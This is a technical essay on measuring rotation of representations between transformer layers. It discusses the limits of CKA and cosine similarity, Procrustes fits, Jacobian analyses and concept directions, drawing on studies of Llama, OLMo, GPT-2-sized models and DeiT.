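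Similarity between distant layers is even weaker evidence of what the layers do. CKA compares the stream at two depths, not the updates that individual layers add to it, so the stream after layer 25 could resemble the stream after layer 2 even if the two layers compute quite different things. Usama and Jung grouped together six early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Skipping one of these layers raised perplexity by 312 on average, compared with about 4 for a layer between 7 and 17, so keeping only one layer from such a group does not preserve what the others did.

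Removing a layer is also an imperfect measure of its function. The layers above it receive vectors unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage comes from the mismatch. And if two layers can do the same job, removing either one alone may do no damage, even though the model needs one of them. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important.

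High similarity between a layer's input and output is a reason to try removing the layer, and it is quick to compute. Choosing a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers by cosine similarity took about nine minutes on one GPU, while choosing them by removing layers and measuring accuracy took 4.6 hours on average. A sensible compromise is to shortlist layers by similarity, then remove them one at a time and test the model on the tasks it has to perform, including some that require writing text, before any retraining.

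## Can an index that ignores rotation say anything about rotation?

Linear CKA can rule out a pure rotation, but it can't detect or measure one. It equals 1 exactly when the two centered representations differ only by a rotation and a uniform scale factor. A layer that changes nothing scores 1, and so does a layer that rotates everything by 90°. A score below 1 shows that the layer did something other than rotate and rescale, but not how much it rotated.

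CKA is the cosine between two Gram matrices, so it reaches 1 only when they are proportional. In that case, the angles between tokens are the same at both layers, and all the distances between tokens have grown or shrunk by the same factor. If the layers have equal width, one rotation and one rescaling always map one arrangement of tokens onto the other. A mean canonical correlation of 1 is consistent with even more kinds of change, because any invertible linear map produces it.

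In the two-dimensional example of the four-token rectangle, a 90° turn gave a CKA of 1 and a cosine of 0. The same holds in more dimensions. Suppose tokens vary equally along 100 directions, grouped into 50 perpendicular planes. If a layer turns every plane by 90°, each token's vector becomes perpendicular to its old one, and CKA is still 1. If the layer turns only one plane, CKA is still 1, but the average cosine is 0.98. Sample-wise cosine similarity is sensitive to rotation, but it can easily miss a rotation that affects few directions.

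CKA does fall when features turn relative to one another. Suppose two uncorrelated features of equal variance lie along perpendicular directions, and a layer changes the angle between those directions to θ. Then:

CKA = 1/√(1 + cos²θ)

If both features turn by 30° together, the angle θ between them stays at 90° and CKA is 1. If one turns by 30° towards the other, θ becomes 60° and CKA falls to 0.89. The score is the same whichever feature moved. The canonical correlations stay at 1 unless the two directions merge.

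In one setting, agreement that ignores rotation does determine the axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove this in *Contravariance Theory* for two networks that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. If their representations match up to an affine map both before and after that function, and the task uses each coordinate's nonlinearity, then the coordinates must match, apart from order and scale. The theorem doesn't apply to neighbouring points on a residual stream, because a transformer applies no such function to the stream itself.

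### Why a turn between layers is real

Between separately trained models, a rotation may reflect only an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into features, was trained on one copy and reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single fitted rotation, it did nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on.

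Within one model, a rotation is arbitrary in this way only if it applies to the whole stream, with the weights rotated to match. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that such a rotation carries through every step of a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly. If a layer's input is rotated, its update is rotated in the same way, and normalization preserves the rotation because it only changes lengths. The next layer therefore also receives a rotated input, and the same argument applies to it.

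Normalization in standard models limits this symmetry. Root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm) divides a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't affect, but then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. As McCann notes, one must fold these gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before the symmetry holds. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so the symmetry covers only rotations that leave this direction fixed, unless one folds the subtraction into the weights too.

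A separate rotation at each layer is not a symmetry. Suppose layer l's vectors become h′(l) = h(l)U(l), with a different matrix U(l) for every layer. The original update rule then turns into:

h′(l+1) = h′(l)U(l)ᵀU(l+1) + f(h(l))U(l+1)

The skip connection passes h′(l) on unchanged, without multiplying it by U(l)ᵀU(l+1), so the equation matches the architecture only if U(l) and U(l+1) are equal. Otherwise, the layer's own update would have to rotate the content into its new direction.

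In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream of small language models, which gave their later layers a new frame. Across 25 training runs with 13 different rotations, the models averaged 26.3% accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 26.6% for ordinary models. The models therefore worked about equally well in any of these frames, but changing frames halfway required an operation on the stream itself.

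A rotation between layers matters to anything that reads a fixed direction. A linear probe trained at layer 10 may fail at layer 20 if the representation has rotated, even if the CKA between the two layers is 1. The model's output matrix also reads the last layer along fixed directions.

### How far one layer can turn a vector

The length of an update limits how far it can turn a token's vector. If the update is r times as long as the vector, with r below 1, the largest possible angle θ satisfies:

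sin θ = r

The tip of the new vector lies on a circle of radius r around the tip of the old one, and the angle is largest where a line from the origin just touches that circle. An update a tenth as long as the vector can therefore turn it by at most 5.7°, but sixteen such turns in the same plane add up to 92°.

| Update length, r | Largest turn per layer | Layers needed to reach 90° | Typical angle if the updates are unrelated |
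|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 16 | 23° |
| 0.3 | 17° | 6 | 39° |
| 0.5 | 30° | 3 | 44° |

The last column gives the angle after the number of layers in the previous column, assuming that each update is perpendicular to the current vector and unrelated to the other updates. Adjacent layers can therefore be very similar even when the vector turns through a large angle across the network, but only if the layers keep turning it in the same direction.

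Real updates vary in length with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the updates' relative length drops sharply near the middle of the network. Later layers, except for the last few, change the stream much less, so the bound is tighter for most layers in the second half of this model.

In GPT-2, the bound is uninformative at the first layer. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports that the average vector is 10.92 times as long after this layer as before it, so the typical update is much longer than the vector it is added to. The cosine between the input embeddings and every later layer is close to 0, but a cosine this low need not involve any rotation. If the update were perpendicular to the embedding, the old content would still be in place, and the growth in length alone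 would reduce the cosine to 1/10.92, or about 0.09.

A token's vector can also change direction without the whole representation rotating. A rotation applies the same matrix to every token, while new content can turn each token's vector in its own direction. Telling these apart requires fitting the shared rotation.

### Fitting a rotation and checking what it explains

An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation R that brings the earlier layer X as close as possible to the later layer Y. It has an exact solution. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. The Procrustes distance used earlier is the error left after this fit. The useful quantity here is how much the fit reduces the error:

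1. Remove tokens with massive activations, center both layers, and set some tokens aside for testing.
2. Multiply X by the single number that brings it closest to Y, so that uniform growth doesn't count as rotation. The remaining error is the "no fit" baseline.
3. Fit a rotation together with a scale factor.
4. Fit a general linear map, which can also stretch and flatten.
5. Compare the three errors on the test tokens, as shares of Y's variance.

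The table shows the results for tokens that vary equally in all directions, with enough tokens to make sampling error negligible.

| What the layer does | CKA | Average cosine | Error, no fit | Error, rotation | Error, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns every plane by 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretches half the directions by 1.5 and halves the others | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
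| Adds an unrelated update half as long as the vector | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Turns every plane by 30° and adds the same update | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

CKA gives the last two layers the same score, although only one of them rotates the representation. The cosine is nearly the same in the first three rows, although something different happens in each. Comparing the errors distinguishes all four rows. A drop from the first error to the second suggests rotation, a drop from the second to the third suggests stretching, and any remaining error comes from new content or a nonlinear change.

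In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) developed a finer version of this sequence. They compared representations of the same texts or images under two prompts, but the method would also work for two layers. Their first map is a shift. The next two add rotation with uniform scaling, then separate scaling of each axis. The last two are a general affine map and a small neural network. They scored each map on held-out inputs, where a more flexible map can do worse than a simpler one.

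They also inserted the mapped vectors into the model to see whether its behavior changed as the fit predicted. The shift and the rotation explained much of the variance, but only the affine map nearly recovered the geometry of the second prompt's task. A rotation can therefore account for most of the movement and still miss what matters for the output. One could test a layer the same way, by replacing it with its fitted rotation and measuring how well the model still works.

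Testing on separate tokens is essential because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 294,528 for a width of 768 and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. With few tokens, a Procrustes fit can therefore find a good match between unrelated layers. As a precaution, one can fit the rotation between two layers on a subset of the training data and apply it to the validation data, as *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes.

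Even a correctly computed fit can give a nonzero rotation when a layer only stretches the representations. Suppose the token representations have four times as much variance horizontally as vertically, and a layer stretches them by a factor of 1.5 along one diagonal and halves them along the other. The best-fitting rotation is then about 17°, because most tokens lie near the horizontal axis and the stretch moves them towards the first diagonal. A fair control would fit a pure stretch, meaning a symmetric map with no negative scaling factors, and check whether adding a rotation explains anything more.

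The size of the fitted rotation R is a poor measure by itself. Researchers often report it as the distance ‖R − I‖, where I is the identity matrix. Two unrelated rotations of a 768-dimensional space are typically √(2 × 768), or about 39, apart. If most directions hold little variance, noise largely determines how R rotates them, and the distance can approach 39 even when the high-variance directions hardly moved. The reduction in error on test tokens avoids this problem because it gives low-variance directions little weight.

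### Does agreement between cosine and CKA rule out rotation?

Jiang and colleagues argued that the layers of a transformer differ by little or no rotation. In DeiT-S, a small image transformer, they used cosine similarity and CKA to compare each layer's classification token with that of the last hidden layer. The two measures followed the same trend on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Since rotation would lower cosine similarity but not CKA, they took this as evidence of hardly any rotation between layers.

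This inference can fail because both measures also fall when layers add new content. In the earlier example, each layer adds an unrelated update 0.3 times as long as the original vector. We can compare two versions of that example, both with equal variance in all directions. In the first, the layers only add these updates. In the second, each layer also rotates the whole representation by 5°, always in the same planes.

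| Layers apart | CKA in both versions | Cosine without rotation | Cosine with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

In this simple model, the representation has turned by 50° after ten layers, but the cosine and CKA still fall together, and their values are closer than they would be without the rotation. If nothing rotates, the cosine equals the square root of CKA, so a test for rotation would have to compare their levels as well as their trends. Real updates don't have this regular shape, so fitting the rotation directly is safer.

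Jiang and colleagues' results for adjacent layers are stronger evidence. For most images, the cosine between one layer's vector and the next was high, which rules out a large rotation of the whole representation in a single step but not many small ones. In their maps, the vectors of distant layers were almost at right angles, which could be the result of many small rotations or of new content.

They then trained two nine-layer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers) to recognize handwritten digits, one with skip connections and one without. To see how useful each layer's representation already was, they applied the last layer's classifier to it and measured the accuracy. Without skip connections, a layer's CKA with the last layer could be high even where the cosine and the accuracy were low. With skip connections, CKA followed the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that skip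 connections eliminate the ambiguity of rotation.

That conclusion holds in one sense. Without skip connections, nothing ties coordinate 5 of one layer to coordinate 5 of the next, so a low cosine between the layers means little. Skip connections give the layers shared coordinates, and the experiment shows that this makes a practical difference. But layers with shared coordinates can still differ by a rotation, which the shared coordinates make measurable. The experiment also doesn't show that the layers without skip connections differed mainly by a rotation, since renumbered neurons or a moderate stretch could produce a similar pattern. A Procrustes fit on both networks would have tested this.

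### Rotation in a 12-layer language model

Oskin fitted rotations in language models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The measurements come from the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit accounted for all of the change.

Across the last layers, from 8 to 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 0.38 of the change in the stream, and Oskin also reports that 64% of the later state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. From layer 1 to layer 6, the figures were 0.33 and 81%. Each pair adds up to more than 100%, so the two figures must be shares of different totals. Fitting separate rotations for 44 kinds of token didn't help. For the tokens that moved furthest from the output directions, a rotation explained 0.20 of the change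 on average.

These figures may understate rotation somewhat, because the fit as Oskin describes it has no scale factor and the vectors grew by a factor of 1.74 across the last layers. Even if the later state were a perfectly rotated and enlarged copy of the earlier one, the fit would leave 18% of the later state's squared length unexplained. But growth alone can't account for the low figures, and Oskin reasonably concludes that the model produces its prediction mostly by adding new content in the last layers, rather than by rotating earlier content towards the output.

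#### Concepts that turn together

The same models gave a very different result for the positions of concepts. Oskin fitted one rotation per layer to about 250,000 token vectors, then used it to predict where the concepts would be at the next layer. The predictions had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that the concepts stayed where they were. This was a demanding test because the rotations were fitted without any information about the concepts.

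The average turn was 29° per layer. This agrees with the baseline, since assuming no movement would give an R² of 0.75 if every direction turned by 29°. That is a large turn for one layer. By the earlier bound, it requires an update at least 0.48 times as long as the vector being turned, so 29° probably doesn't apply to the middle of a deep model whose layers make much smaller updates.

The 0.93 and the 0.38 don't contradict each other, because they are shares of different quantities. The 0.93 is a share of the concepts' positions, and assuming that the concepts don't move already explains 0.76. The 0.38 is a share of the change. By that measure, the rotation explains (0.93 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or 0.71, for concepts, which is still almost twice as much as for tokens across the last layers. Two differences probably account for the remaining gap. The concept figure covers a single layer, while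 the token figure covers several, over which new content accumulates. A concept's position also probably averages over many tokens, which cancels much of the content specific to each one.

It is less clear whether training produces this rotation for a purpose. Oskin approximates each layer's update by a linear map A and splits A into a symmetric part, which stretches, and an antisymmetric part, which turns. The antisymmetric part has a relative size of 0.675 to 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix, so an arbitrary linear map would turn the stream about as much. The rotation is real, but it could be a side effect of reading from some directions and writing to others.

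*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) gives some support to this view. Each neuron in a feed-forward sublayer has one set of weights that reads from the stream and another that writes to it. The study compared the trained pairing of these weights with random re-pairings. In every layer and training run examined, the trained pairing had a larger symmetric part, which corresponds to stretching. Its antisymmetric part, which corresponds to turning, was larger in some layers and smaller in others.

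#### Six larger models

Oskin also describes a study by Sunit Bhattacharya and Ravi Shankar Kolli, *An analysis of residual-stream geometry across transformer depth* (2026). In six instruction-tuned models, they split each step between layers into a rotation and a remainder, and found the remainder was largest at the final step. This fits Oskin's finding that the last layers mainly write new content.

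Bhattacharya and Kolli also warn that the size of their fitted rotations may only reflect how far apart any two rotations are in a high-dimensional space. This warning applies less to the 29° turn in Oskin's models, because it corresponds to a distance ‖R − I‖ of 13.9, well below the 39 expected by chance.

### What layer Jacobians add

Another approach measures how a layer responds to small changes in its input. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that turns a small change in its input vector into the resulting change in its output. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples from Wikipedia articles.

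They found that about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. Each pair describes a plane in which a small change turns while it grows or shrinks. This share is not strong evidence of rotation, because a random matrix has nearly the same share. A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with 4,096 rows and columns has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex. The share also doesn't indicate how large the turns are. The pair 1 ± 0.01i counts as complex but turns its plane by only 0.6°.

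Fernando and Guitchounts's measure of self-alignment is more informative. It is the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the 64 output directions in which those responses appear. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric map and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They call the early layers near-pure rotators and the late ones nearly symmetric.

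Low overlap can also occur without rotation. Suppose a layer keeps its whole input, detects a feature along one direction, and writes a strong response along another. The overlap is low because the two directions differ, but the original feature hasn't moved. The early Jacobians are therefore consistent with either adding new content or rotating old content.

Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the skip connection's contribution to the Jacobian and found that the remainder had an overlap below about 0.20 at every depth. The late layers are nearly symmetric mainly because the skip connection makes up more of their Jacobian. They still read from some directions and write to others, but they change the stream less, so they can rotate it less.

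An untrained copy of OLMo was almost symmetric from the second layer on. Training reduced the overlap from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers, from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers, and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. So the pattern is largely learned, but it isn't clear how much of it is rotation.

Jacobians also describe responses to small disturbances, not how the actual token vectors move between layers. Oskin compared the average Jacobian of the update with the linear map that best predicts the update from the token vectors. The cosine between the two was 0.44 on real token vectors and 0.98 on artificial Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance, so the difference comes from the non-Gaussian shape of the real data. We therefore can't assume that a result about Jacobians also holds for a Procrustes fit.

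### Concept directions that change between layers

The largest set of measurements, in Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), concerns single concepts and covers 17 of them in 29 language models, or 493 concept-model pairs. For each concept, Henry collected sentences that express it and matching sentences that don't. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Henry then compared the direction at the start and end of a range of layers in which the two groups become most distinct.

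The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73°. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the pairs. Sampling error can't explain values this low, because Henry estimates that it alone would only lower the cosine to about 0.970. If anything, the method understates the change, because Henry takes absolute values, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged.

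However, a direction can change this much without any rotation. Henry estimates the direction separately at each layer, so the cosine doesn't show what happened to the original content. Suppose the old difference between the groups stays unchanged, and the layers add a new difference at right angles to it, about 3.4 times as long. The cosine between the old and new directions is then 0.285. Something like this is plausible, because Henry records only the last token of each sentence. In early layers, that token's vector mostly reflects the last word. Later, attention adds information from the rest of the sentence.

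Two more measurements would help separate these explanations. One is to test whether the old direction still distinguishes the two groups of sentences at the later layer, which it should if the layers only added content but not if the content has turned. The other is to fit a rotation to ordinary tokens, as Oskin did, and check whether it carries all 17 directions to their new positions. If each concept turned in its own way, no single rotation would fit them all, and the relations between concepts would also change.

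### Can small directions turn while large ones stay put?

Token vectors can keep nearly the same direction while some of their content rotates completely. Suppose 50 directions hold 95% of the variance and 500 others share the remaining 5%. The first 50 stay in place, and the table shows three things that could happen to the other 500.

| What happens to the small directions | CKA | Average cosine of tokens | Cosine of a concept among the small directions |
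|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They all turn by 90° | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Unrelated content replaces them | 0.9997 | 0.95 | about 0 |

A researcher who looked only at CKA and the average cosine would miss the change in the last two rows. CKA can in theory distinguish a rotation from a replacement, because only the rotation gives exactly 1, but sampling error would easily hide a difference of 0.0003.

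The bound on turning is also much weaker for small components. An update a tenth as long as a token's vector can turn the whole vector by at most 5.7°. If the update affects only a component that holds 5% of the vector's squared length, it can rotate that component by 26°, or by 60° if the component holds 1%. The high cosine that Jiang and colleagues found between neighbouring layers is therefore compatible with the large turns in concept directions that Henry reports, if the concepts lie mostly in low-variance directions. It is equally compatible with new content in those directions.

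To estimate how far a layer turns each direction, one can fit a linear map from the earlier layer to the later one. One then applies the map to a principal component of the earlier layer and measures the angle between the component and the result. This angle is zero if the layer only adds unrelated content and grows as the layer turns the component, although a stretch can also change it. Grouping the components by variance shows whether the angles differ between high-variance and low-variance components.

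This test needs many tokens. In the example above, suppose no direction rotates and the layer adds an unrelated update 0.3 times as long as the token's vector. With 1,000 tokens, noise alone would lower the measured cosine for a small direction from 1 to about 0.58, which looks like a rotation of 55°. With 100,000 tokens, the measured cosine would stay above 0.99.
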